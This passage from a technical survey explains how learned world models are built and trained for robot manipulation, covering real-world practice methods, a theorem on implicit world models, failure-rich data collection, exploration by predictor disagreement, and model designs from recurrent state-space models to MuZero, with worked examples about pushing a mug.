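### The case for a learned simulator

AI systems have surpassed people in games and competition mathematics, where a trial costs almost nothing. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that the cost of trials is now the main obstacle in robotics. It proposes that robots practise mostly in a learned simulator and use the real world sparingly, to collect data and check results. Each real trial then improves both the policy and the simulator, as in Sutton's Dyna.

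Yang calls hand-coded simulators "brittle" because their images and physics both differ from reality. This seems too harsh for walking but more convincing for the mug, since a camera can easily record coffee leaving a drinking hole and writing the equations for it would be laborious. New tasks can also take little work to set up in a learned simulator. Yang describes developers using image-editing software to add objects to a starting picture instead of building a 3D model. However, the picture doesn't specify a pasted mug's weight, so the simulator has to infer it from similar-looking mugs.

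A learned simulator also differs from reality, and its errors are harder to spot than a physics engine's. An engineer can read a physics engine's equations and notice that they leave out liquids, for example. With a network, the engineer has to work out which kinds of contact are missing from the training recordings, and a policy trained in the simulator may exploit the resulting errors before the engineer finds them. Even so, the DayDreamer project used a learned simulator to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about an hour.

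### Practising on real robots without a world model

A robot learns much more from real trials if it starts out fairly competent. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, then improved it by trial and error on physical robots. Their three-stage method is called Recap.

First, the robots attempt the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. Next, a second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success, and the program uses these predictions to grade every recorded action. Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 85. The robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so the action gets a grade of +5, called its advantage. Finally,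 the policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action labeled "positive" if its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot runs, the program sets the label to "positive", and the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

| Task | Attempts on real robots | Expert interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 | None | Over 90% success after the first round, 50% more items per hour after the second |
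| Assembling boxes | 2 rounds of 960 | In 360 attempts per round | About 90% success at folding and at labelling the box, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar up | 2 rounds of 600 | None | 97% success |

Amin and colleagues count attempts rather than hours, but their time limits allow a rough conversion. If no attempt ran past its limit, the 600 attempts in the first row took at most 33 robot-hours and the 1,920 box attempts took at most 320, not counting resets. They acknowledge that the system still relies on people for labels, corrections and resets. They also describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robots mostly repeat what already works, and new solutions come from randomness in the policy or from the experts. The mug-pushing robot that settled on gentle pushes had the same limitation.

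Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. After four hours of practice, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data, the policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Much of that gain came before the practice, when training on stored recordings raised the score to 0.88. The recordings included failures and play data in which people deliberately explored what could go wrong.

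The scores for the four long tasks, such as making tea, are also averages over steps, not success rates. A robot that failed one of eight steps in every attempt would score 0.88 without ever completing the task. The average score on these tasks was 0.68 with demonstrations alone, 0.79 after training on the stored recordings and 0.91 after the live practice. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly model safety.

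Practice can be much shorter when it covers only the hardest moment of a task. To train a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable, Physical Intelligence left the large policy unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its actions during the insertion. After 15 minutes of data, half of the robot's insertions were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset. Real hardware is well suited to practicing such moments because a physics engine is least reliable when small errors in contact decide the outcome.

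Adding robots speeds up data collection but also adds maintenance. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that improved a shared policy by imitating their own successes, with extra practice on the parts that resembled recent failures. This is supervised learning on the robots' own trials, without a reward to maximise. On two robots that had supplied no training data, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults because the other robots kept working, but people still had to label every attempt and reset every scene.

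### Whether a policy has learned to predict

None of these systems trains a network to predict what the robot will see next. Recap's value function comes closest, but it predicts only how long success will take. Still, a policy that performs well may have had to learn what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any sufficiently general agent must have learned this, however it was trained.

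The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the mark, then return to the start", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

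Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A world model, in this setting, is a list of all these probabilities. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines each one with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a certain push tips the mug over with probability p = 0.3, and the arm can stand the mug up again. The robot's goal is either to move left first and then tip the mug at most r times in ten pushes, or to move right first and then tip it more than r times in ten pushes. The best policy picks the more likely alternative, so its first move reveals which one that is.

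The chance of at most two tips in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore moves right when r is 0, 1 or 2, and left when r is 3 or more. Someone who knows nothing about the mug can infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, and the error bound allows for this. For p = 0.3 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, and at most 0.09 if it achieves 50%. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the push tips the mug once in 100 times, the bound for the 90% agent is 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself. A competent agent could therefore have learned nothing about a one-in-a-hundred accident, and in robotics such accidents can be expensive.

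Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, and a second theorem shows that its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Brooks's toy-car robots, which avoided whatever was in front of them, were closer to this kind of agent, so they aren't counterexamples to the first result.

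Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided that δ is below one half, and it may see only part of the state. But the goals still refer to the true hidden state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He also warns that the result might fail if speed mattered, because the proof sets no limit on how long the agent can wander at random. Both restrictions are serious for a robot that relies on a camera and has to finish its task by a deadline.

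The robots in the previous section have not shown the competence that the theorem requires. They fold shirts and make tea, but nobody has tested whether they can tip a mug exactly as often as asked. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether their policies contain a world model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, and that this is a reason to build one explicitly. The first point follows from the theorem, but the second is less clear. One could equally argue that developers should train for competence and let the agent learn a model in the process, since the theorem doesn't establish which approach needs less data. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its implicit model to plan. Extracting the probabilities takes many bets for each combination of state and action, which is feasible with 20 states but not with camera images, so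 an engineer who wants to know where the mug will go still has to train a predictor.

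## Recording data that show what actions do

Engineers made most existing robot recordings to train policies by imitation, so the recordings mainly show tasks going well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes these datasets as heavily biased towards success. A predictor also has to learn what follows a bad action. For the mug on the bench, engineers can collect four kinds of recordings:

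| | Example | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An operator pushes the mug to the mark | Long, competent attempts | Few mistakes, and the operator may know more than the camera shows |
| Play data | The robot pushes, lifts and knocks the mug with no fixed goal | Many kinds of contact | Much repetition |
| Failures | The fingertip misses the mug or tips it over | The results of mistakes | Rare unless someone causes them |
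| Repeated starts | A person puts the mug back in the same place, and the robot tries a different push | The effect of changing only the action | Slow, and never exact on a real bench |

For every step, the log should contain the camera images, the command, the measured joint angles and the time. It should also record who or what chose the command, whether the attempt succeeded, and any relevant fact the camera can't see, such as whether a mug was full.

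### Models that always predict success

If every recording shows a gripper closing around the mug at the right moment and lifting it, a model can fit the recordings perfectly without using the command, by predicting a lift whenever the gripper is around the mug.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose the recordings contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then for any predictor f(x, a), there is another predictor, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), that ignores the action and fits the data equally well, because the two agree on every recorded example. A trained network may still learn to use the action, but such data don't force it to.

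Recording several attempts from the same start removes this shortcut. Suppose one attempt succeeds and another fails because the gripper closes too early. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same chance of success, and its best choice is 50%. With the usual logarithmic penalty, that choice is penalized ln 2, or about 0.69, per attempt, however long the training lasts. A predictor that uses the action can bring the penalty close to zero. If m such pairs occur among n recorded attempts, ignoring the action adds at least (2m/n) × 0.69 to the average penalty.

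Several released models appear to have learned the shortcut. Xu and colleagues altered the actions in recordings from a two-armed robot by freezing them, reversing their order or opening both grippers. Each change shifted a model's predicted success score by less than 0.01. On simulated tasks, another model gave failing actions an average score of 0.601 and successful actions from the same starting points an average of 0.603.

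The problem also appears in predicted video. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five released models on simulated grasps, many of them misplaced or mistimed. It compared them with a baseline that copies the first frame and so predicts that nothing moves. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4% below the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. One of the five, Cosmos3 Nano, had learned much more about where the robot would go than about what it would do to the object. It beat the baseline by 38% on gripper motion but by only 3% on object motion.

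Such errors can look convincing. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean, successful lift.

### Causing failures on purpose

Xu and colleagues propose a way to repair such models, called CureWM:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment to change it.
2. Leave the earlier commands as they were, and alter the later ones so that the robot, for example, grips too weakly, tilts its wrist or lets go early. Make several versions of different severity.
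3. Run each version from the original starting point, in simulation or on the robot, and record whether it fails.
4. Train the model further on the failures, the altered attempts that still succeeded, and the original data.

The third step is necessary because many altered attempts still succeed. Of the 822 in the simulated training set, only 242 failed. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 as failures, the model's predictions for successful actions became too pessimistic.

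With correct labels, the share of failing actions that scored above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. This measure can mislead, because a model that predicts failure for everything would get a perfect result. On one group of tasks, only 2.5% of failing actions scored above 0.5, but only 1% of successful ones did. The gap between the average scores of successful and failing actions is more informative. It rose from 0.003 to 0.282 in the main run, although the share of successful attempts wrongly scored as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

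Ordinary failures helped much less. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 that a policy had produced by itself, with the same number per task. The gap was 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations and 0.014 for the other. This result favours repeated starts, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

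The method also worked on a real arm that picked up a cup and put it down. In 30 tests with failing actions, the model predicted something like success 27 times before the repair and 10 times after it. But better prediction has not yet led to better control. Using the repaired model to choose among candidate actions gave no clear benefit. In one simulated kitchen, a network that both predicts and acts opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before a short period of training on altered grasps, and in 17 afterward.

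Zhao and colleagues produced failures on a larger scale. They simulated 62,000 attempts, shifting or rotating the gripper or changing when it closed. Training on a selection of these attempts, about half of them failures, reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 25% but increased that of another model, DreamDojo, by 23%.

The data must still include successful attempts. Adding attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object reduced the error on such contacts by 18%, but recordings of successful holds were best for learning that a held object stays in the gripper.

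### Letting the robot play

Altered demonstrations produce only the mistakes that someone thought of. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a robot finds others by itself. A vision-language model proposes a task based on the scene, such as "push the object forward", and a vision-language-action model attempts it. The first model varies its wording because unfamiliar wording makes the second behave less predictably. As a result, the robot misses, drops and bumps into things in many different ways. It can play for up to eight hours without supervision because its joint movement is limited and it is instructed to retrieve objects that drift out of reach.

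Yin and colleagues compared a model trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of demonstrations, testing both on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The model trained on play had only 2% less visual error than the other on clips of successful attempts, but 8–18% less on clips of missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions. Adding more play continued to help up to 30 hours, while adding more demonstrations helped only slightly.

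The model trained on six hours of play by a human operator had intermediate results on most kinds of failure. But when the models were used to predict how well various policies would do, it did worst and often produced blurry images. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can make a model worse if it doesn't resemble what policies do.

Robot play also avoids the problem of the operator who knew which mugs were full, because both networks base their choices on logged images. The main drawback is that the robot wastes time on tasks whose results the world model already predicts well, because its choice of tasks doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

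### Choosing the next experiment

A robot can reduce this waste by trying actions for which its model's predictions are uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several predictors on the same data, with different random starting values, and check how much their predictions disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used this disagreement as a reward for exploring, an idea from older work on active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training examples.

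Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, define disagreement as the variance of the predictions:

D(s, a) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here s is the latent state, a is the action, K is the number of predictors, μₖ is the prediction of predictor k, and μ̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose five predictors estimate how far a push will slide the mug. For a gentle push, they predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm. The average is 2.0, and D = (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.005. For a hard push, they predict 4, 7, 5, 9 and 5 cm. The average is 6, and D = (4 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 4. The robot tries the hard push because its D is larger. As the robot adds the results to the training data, the predictions for hard pushes move closer together, so D falls and the robot chooses hard pushes less often.

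If the robot were rewarded for large prediction errors instead, it would keep repeating actions with random outcomes. Suppose a tipped mug rolls 10 cm to the left or to the right, with equal probability. The best prediction of its position is the average, 0, so the squared error stays at 100 cm² and the robot keeps tipping mugs. With enough data, however, all five predictors settle on 0, so they no longer disagree and the robot gets no reward for tipping mugs.

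Sekar and colleagues' system, Plan2Explore, also looks ahead. It trains a world model and five small predictors on the data collected so far. It then trains a policy inside the world model to reach situations where the predictors will disagree. The system runs this policy in the environment, adds the new data, and repeats the cycle. After exploring this way without reward, it learned tasks inside its model and almost matched an agent that had received rewards throughout. All 20 tasks were simulated. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same principle to autonomous driving.

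Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the predictors share. Five predictors trained on the operator's recordings will all predict that hard pushes never spill, so D will be close to zero and the robot will have no reason to test the one action whose effect they predict incorrectly. On real hardware, disagreement can also be high for actions that might break something, so the robot needs limits on what it may try.

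### Video without recorded actions

Latent actions, the codes that a network learns for itself, can stand in for the motor commands that video of people lacks. *Segment to Focus* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which works as follows:

1. An inverse model receives two successive frames and outputs a short code, the latent action.
2. A forward model receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. It can't see the second frame, so the code has to describe the change. The code is too short to contain the whole frame.
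3. A small set of robot recordings with known commands teaches another network to translate the codes into commands.

The last step produces a policy. To predict the effect of a particular command with a world model, however, a planner needs the opposite translation, from commands to codes.

Two systems from 2024 made the approach popular. Google DeepMind's Genie learned latent actions from videos of platform games, and people could then play inside its generated videos by choosing among those actions. LAPA used latent actions to pretrain a vision-language-action model on video before it learned from labelled robot data. More recently, DreamDojo learned from a large collection of first-person videos of people, then transferred what it had learned to robots. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it was one of the two models whose predictions were worse than simply repeating the first frame, though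 the tests used simulated scenes, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The code describes whatever changes most, which may not be the action. If a hand pushes a mug 1 cm while a curtain blows across half the picture, a short code reduces the prediction error more by describing the curtain. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) cites earlier work showing that latent actions may capture such background changes instead of the agent's actions when the background varies more. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found that using the labelled actions while learning the codes worked better than saving the same labels for the translation step.

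The code may also contain the result of an action. Suppose a robot pushes two mugs identically, and one slides while the other tips. The inverse model takes each outcome as input, so it can give the pushes different codes, one of which means "the mug tips". The forward model then looks accurate, but the robot has no motor command that selects that code.

Even perfect codes for hand movements would leave some important facts unknown. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images alone do not fully determine forces and contact. Hidden knowledge also causes the same problem as in the operator's recordings. If the people in the videos pushed hard only on empty mugs, the model will predict no spills when given the code for a hard push. A few robot recordings can link that code to a motor command, but they correct the prediction only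 if they include hard pushes on full mugs.

### One model for several robots

Recordings from different robots are also hard to combine, because the third number in a command may move the elbow of one arm and the wrist of another. One solution is to give the model a picture for each future frame, showing the robot in its planned pose as the camera would see it. The picture shows where each command will move the arm, so the model mainly has to learn how objects respond.

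Three research groups compared such pictures with numerical inputs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, drew the robot's full surface and added depth, which helps show whether the gripper is touching an object or just in front of it. Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, drew only a skeleton of lines and dots. Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues (2026), in *Render the Robot, Generate the World*, gave the model both the full picture of the robot and the numbers. The table shows image accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. An increase of 1 dB cuts squared pixel error by about 21%. The figures are comparable only within a row.

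| Test | Numbers, or a code learned from them | Picture of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, real Franka arm | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated humanoid | 17.7 | 24.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated UR5 arm absent from training | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Wu and Gao, four robots | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| Jangir and colleagues, Franka arm in a new laboratory | 20.1 | 21.3 (with numbers) |
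| Jangir and colleagues, UR5e arm with new objects | 30.1 | 30.3 (with numbers) |

Pictures did better than numbers in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Part of the gain comes from drawing the robot correctly, which matters less than predicting the mug. Kim and colleagues therefore used an automatic judge to classify each attempt in the predicted videos as a success or failure. In one simulator, the judge was right 66% of the time with pictures and 49% with numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, the figures were 75% and 71%.

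The amount of detail in the picture seems to matter little. In Wu and Gao's tests, skeletons and full surfaces gave statistically indistinguishable results. They also used their model to rank seven robot policies. The skeleton version's ranking was closest to the real-world one, but the version with a learned code had a slightly higher correlation with the real success rates (0.87 against 0.85). Seven policies are too few to tell whether such a small difference is real.

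The picture must show the robot's planned motion rather than its recorded motion. When a gripper closes on a mug, its fingers stop at the mug's sides, but they close completely if the grasp misses. A model that receives the logged finger positions can therefore infer the outcome from them. Kim and colleagues avoid this by running the commands in a simulation that contains only the robot. A model trained on logged poses scored 22.4 dB when tested with logged poses, but 21.1 dB with planned poses, the only kind available before the robot acts. A model trained on planned poses scored 21.7 dB. Planned poses may still reveal something about the outcome, because an operator who sees the mug slip will change the next command.

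A skeleton can represent a human hand as easily as a gripper, so this format also lets models use first-person video without latent actions. When Wu and Gao added about 86,000 clips of people to 95,000 robot clips, accuracy on robot video rose from 23.5 to 24.2 dB. Jangir and colleagues added data from people and two more robots to a model trained on three robot arms. Accuracy rose by 0.2–0.5 dB in four of six tests, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.2 dB in the other. Human video seems to help a little, but these scores measure whole images, so they do not show how much the models learned about contact.

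Variety matters more than the number of clips. Wu and Gao kept 181,000 of 2.2 million episodes after removing unsuitable clips and near-duplicates. One dataset, in which most clips showed almost the same places or tasks, shrank from a million episodes to 66,000.

Drawing the robot requires a geometric model of it and the camera's exact position, which many datasets leave out. Jangir and colleagues recovered this position for more than 45,000 demonstrations by adjusting a virtual camera until the drawn robot matched the video. Anyone making new recordings can avoid this work by measuring the camera's position and saving it with the log.

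## Choosing what to predict and training the predictor

After making the recordings, engineers have to decide what the model should predict. The obvious choice is the next camera image, but most of its pixels show the bench and the wall behind it, which a push doesn't change. Every alternative leaves out some information, which the planner then can't use. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state should preserve what its task requires and discard what interferes, and that preserving more information doesn't in itself make it better. For pushing the mug, the state should include the mug's position, whether it is upright and, if possible, whether it is full.

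Most world models use one of five designs, or a mixture of them:

| Design | What it predicts | What it tends to lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | A latent state from which a decoder can redraw the image | Small objects | Capacity spent on the background |
| Joint-embedding prediction | Learned features of the next image | Whatever is hard to predict, useful or not | A safeguard against collapse, and no picture to check |
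| Diffusion or flow video model | The next frames | The exact effect of the command | Several runs of a large network per prediction |
| Explicit 3D state | Which parts of space are occupied, and their colour | Anything outside the workspace | Several depth-sensing cameras |
| Value-equivalent model | Present and future rewards | Anything that doesn't affect the reward | Retraining for each new goal |

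### The recurrent state-space model

Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the recurrent state-space model in 2019, and it was the core of the first three versions of their Dreamer agent. Dreamer 4 (2025) uses a transformer instead. The latent state of the recurrent model has two parts. The memory dₜ is deterministic, so the same past always produces the same memory. The sample zₜ is random, so it can differ between two rollouts that start identically. The model consists of these networks:

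- The sequence network updates the memory: dₜ = f(dₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The prior gives the probability of each sample before the camera image arrives: p(zₜ | dₜ).
- The encoder gives the probabilities after the image arrives: q(zₜ | dₜ, oₜ).
- The decoder redraws the image from dₜ and zₜ. Two small networks predict the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ, which records whether the attempt continues.

During a rollout there are no new images, so the model draws each sample from the prior. It can also skip the decoder, which means rollouts take little computation. In DreamerV2, for example, the sample consists of only 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The Dreamer agents train their policies on such rollouts.

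Both parts of the state are useful. Suppose an early nudge barely moves the mug, which suggests that it is full. The memory can carry this information forward, whereas a purely random state would have to preserve it through a new draw at every step. But a purely deterministic state can't represent that a push may either slide the mug or tip it. In Hafner and colleagues' 2019 experiments, removing either part made the agent perform worse.

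DreamerV3, the last version with this design, minimises this loss:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | dₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | dₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | dₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | dₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | dₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | dₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | dₜ)) ])

KL[q ‖ p], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of q × ln(q / p) over all possible samples, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore trains the prior to predict the encoder's output, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce samples that the prior can predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn because an encoder could become perfectly predictable by ignoring the camera. Both terms have a floor of 1, so they stop affecting training when the divergence is below 1.

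### One training step, from image to loss

A toy version uses four-pixel images and a single random variable with two values. After some training, the values stand for "upright" and "tipped". The toy version omits the floor of 1, which is unnecessary with so few variables. In the recording, a hard push tips the mug over and ends the attempt.

1. The sequence network receives the old memory, the old sample ("upright") and the command "push hard", and returns the new memory dₜ.
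2. From dₜ alone, the prior gives a probability of 90% for "upright" and 10% for "tipped".
3. The encoder also receives the new camera image, with brightness values 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives 10% for "upright" and 90% for "tipped".
4. The program calculates the gap: KL = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.758.
5. The program draws a sample from the encoder's distribution and gets "tipped". The decoder turns it into 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.050.
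6. The reward network gave success a probability of 10%, and the attempt failed, which costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The remaining network gave the attempt a 20% chance of continuing, and it ended, which costs −ln 0.8 = 0.223.
7. The total loss is 0.050 + 0.105 + 0.223 + 1.758 + 0.1 × 1.758 = 2.312.

The program then works out how each parameter contributed to the loss and changes each one slightly to reduce the total. Most of the loss comes from the prior, which gave "tipped" a probability of only 10%. If the program applied a step size of 0.1 directly to the two scores behind the prior, that probability would rise to 11.5%. If hard pushes tip two mugs in five, many such updates bring the probability to about 40%.

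The image error ties the samples to the scene, but it also causes the design's main weakness. In a real image, a drop of coffee at the drinking hole might cover three pixels out of thousands, so the loss barely changes if the latent state leaves it out. Kim says that reconstruction can help when a task needs geometry, but hurts when limited capacity goes to details irrelevant to action.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

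A joint-embedding model has no decoder. An encoder E turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a predictor P works out the features of the next image from the current ones and the action. In its simplest form the loss is:

L = ‖ P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

The encoder can leave out the steam above the mug, because no predictor could get it right and the model doesn't have to reconstruct it. But the encoder could also output the same numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be correct and the loss would be zero, even though the features would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. In partial collapse, all the features are copies of just one or two.

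There are three common remedies. I-JEPA, an early model of this type for still images, calculates the target features with a second encoder, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. Training does not adjust the second encoder to reduce the loss. This works well in practice, but a constant output would still have zero loss, so the method depends on training not reaching that solution.

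Another way to prevent collapse is to change the loss. VICReg (2022) adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − σⱼ) for each feature j, where σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation across a batch of images. A collapsed encoder has σⱼ = 0 for every feature, so it gets the full penalty. VICReg also penalizes correlations between features, which discourages them from duplicating one another. LeJEPA (2025) instead pushes the batch's features towards a distribution that is bell-shaped in every direction.

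The simplest way to keep the targets from collapsing is to train the encoder first and then freeze it, as V-JEPA 2 does before it learns from robot data. However, a frozen encoder can't learn to represent a drip that it previously left out.

None of these remedies ensures that the features contain the information the robot needs. A feature that tracks a moving curtain satisfies the variance penalty just as well as one that tracks the mug. Kim makes the related theoretical point that a state can predict future observations correctly while losing distinctions that affect the reward.

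Squared error causes another problem when outcomes are random, because it favours their average. If a feature is −1 for a mug tipped left, +1 for one tipped right and 0 for one upright, the average of the two tipped outcomes describes an upright mug. LeCun's 2022 proposal gives the predictor an extra random input for such cases. Engineers also can't tell whether a prediction makes sense by reading its features, so they have to train a separate decoder or compare the features with those of a known scene.

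### Generating video with diffusion and flow models

A diffusion or flow model generates the next frames by gradually removing noise. It can produce a clear picture of one possible outcome where squared error would give a blurred average. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) sets out the version that several recent robot models use, called rectified flow. During training, the program mixes the recorded future video x with random noise ε:

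x_τ = (1 − τ) × x + τ × ε

Here τ runs from 0, for the clean video, to 1, for pure noise. The network v receives the mixture, τ, the current image and the planned actions, and learns to output the direction from the video to the noise:

L = ‖ v(x_τ, τ; oₜ, actions) − (ε − x) ‖²

For a single pixel, suppose x = 0.8, ε = −0.4 and τ = 0.5. The mixture is 0.2 and the correct output is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network outputs −1.0, the loss is 0.04. The program can also estimate the pixel by subtracting τ times the output from the mixture, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7, compared with the true value of 0.8.

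To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's output back to τ = 0 in small steps. Pure noise doesn't show whether the mug will slide or tip, so the best first output points towards the average of the two outcomes, and a single large step would end there. After a small step, the picture is slightly closer to one outcome, and later steps sharpen it.

Each step requires a full run of a large network. If a run takes 50 milliseconds, 50 steps take 2.5 seconds, which is far too slow for a robot that sends ten commands a second. Developers therefore combine several methods to speed up generation:

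- An autoencoder compresses the video first, so the large network handles far fewer numbers.
- The model generates short chunks in order, each based only on earlier frames. A new command can then take effect in the next chunk, whereas a model that generates the whole clip at once needs every command in advance.
- In consistency distillation, a student network learns to give the same clean result from neighbouring points on a path from noise to video. It can then take a few large steps instead of many small ones.
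- The student trains on frames it generated itself, because it will have to continue from such frames when it runs.

According to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA used both of the last two methods for its November models and reduced the number of steps to four. In the example above, this would cut the time per chunk to 0.2 seconds.

Like DAgger, training on generated frames exposes the network to situations that its own errors produce. But nobody has recorded what a real mug would do after a wrongly drawn frame, so the method can keep the video from degrading into noise and still leave the mug in the wrong place.

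### Explicit 3D states

A video model can change the shape of a mug when the camera moves, because its state doesn't have to represent the mug as a solid object. One solution is to predict the scene in three dimensions. Wang, Chou and colleagues present a system that does this, 3D World Simulator, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*.

In their set-up, three fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists produce a cloud of coloured points, or particles. An encoder sorts the particles into small cubes of space called voxels and compresses these into a coarse grid of features. A second network takes the recent grids and the robot's action and predicts the next grid directly, without diffusion. A decoder then turns the grid back into particles, which software can draw from any viewpoint. Particles can also represent readings from touch sensors.

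The grid gives the predictor a consistent target because each voxel stays in the same place. A point cloud has no fixed order and its number of points changes from frame to frame, so it is unclear which predicted point should match which recorded one. Many other 3D models track each particle, but this is difficult when a hand covers the object or cloth folds over itself.

However, fine grids require a lot of computation. A 50 × 50 × 30 cm workspace contains 75,000 voxels that are 1 cm wide, and halving the voxel width increases the number to 600,000. The system therefore predicts on a coarse grid and adds fine detail in the decoder.

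Wang and colleagues report that their model runs at more than 50 frames per second on one graphics card. They also show real robots running policies trained only on data from the model. For policy testing, they show one success and one failure per task, both hand-picked. These examples show that the model can produce both outcomes, but not how often it predicts the right one.

The method assumes that all complicated interaction happens inside a workspace that someone marks out by hand, and that everything outside it is static or easy to calculate. It would suit the mug on the bench but not a robot that walks through a kitchen. Direct prediction also brings back the averaging problem when a push can have several outcomes. A 3D state still describes only surfaces, so it doesn't show whether a closed mug is full.

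### Predicting only what bears on the reward

MuZero, which Google DeepMind published in 2020, keeps even less of the scene. It learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games without ever predicting what the board or the screen would look like. An encoder turns the observations into a latent state, and a second network updates this state for each action. From each state the model predicts the immediate reward r̂, the value v̂ (the total reward still to come) and the probabilities p̂ of the moves that a search would choose. In simplified form, the loss over K recorded actions is:

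L = Σₖ [ (r̂ₖ − rₜ₊ₖ)² + (v̂ₖ − Vₜ₊ₖ)² + H(πₜ₊ₖ, p̂ₖ) ], with k running from 0 to K

V is the value estimated from the rewards that followed, π contains the probabilities that the search produced, and H is the cross-entropy, which penalizes p̂ for giving low probability to moves that have high probability in π. MuZero used K = 5. No term compares the latent state with a later observation.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this approach a theory in 2020. A model is value equivalent to reality, for a chosen set of value functions v, if it gives the same result as reality when a planner calculates:

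expected reward + γ × expected v(next state)

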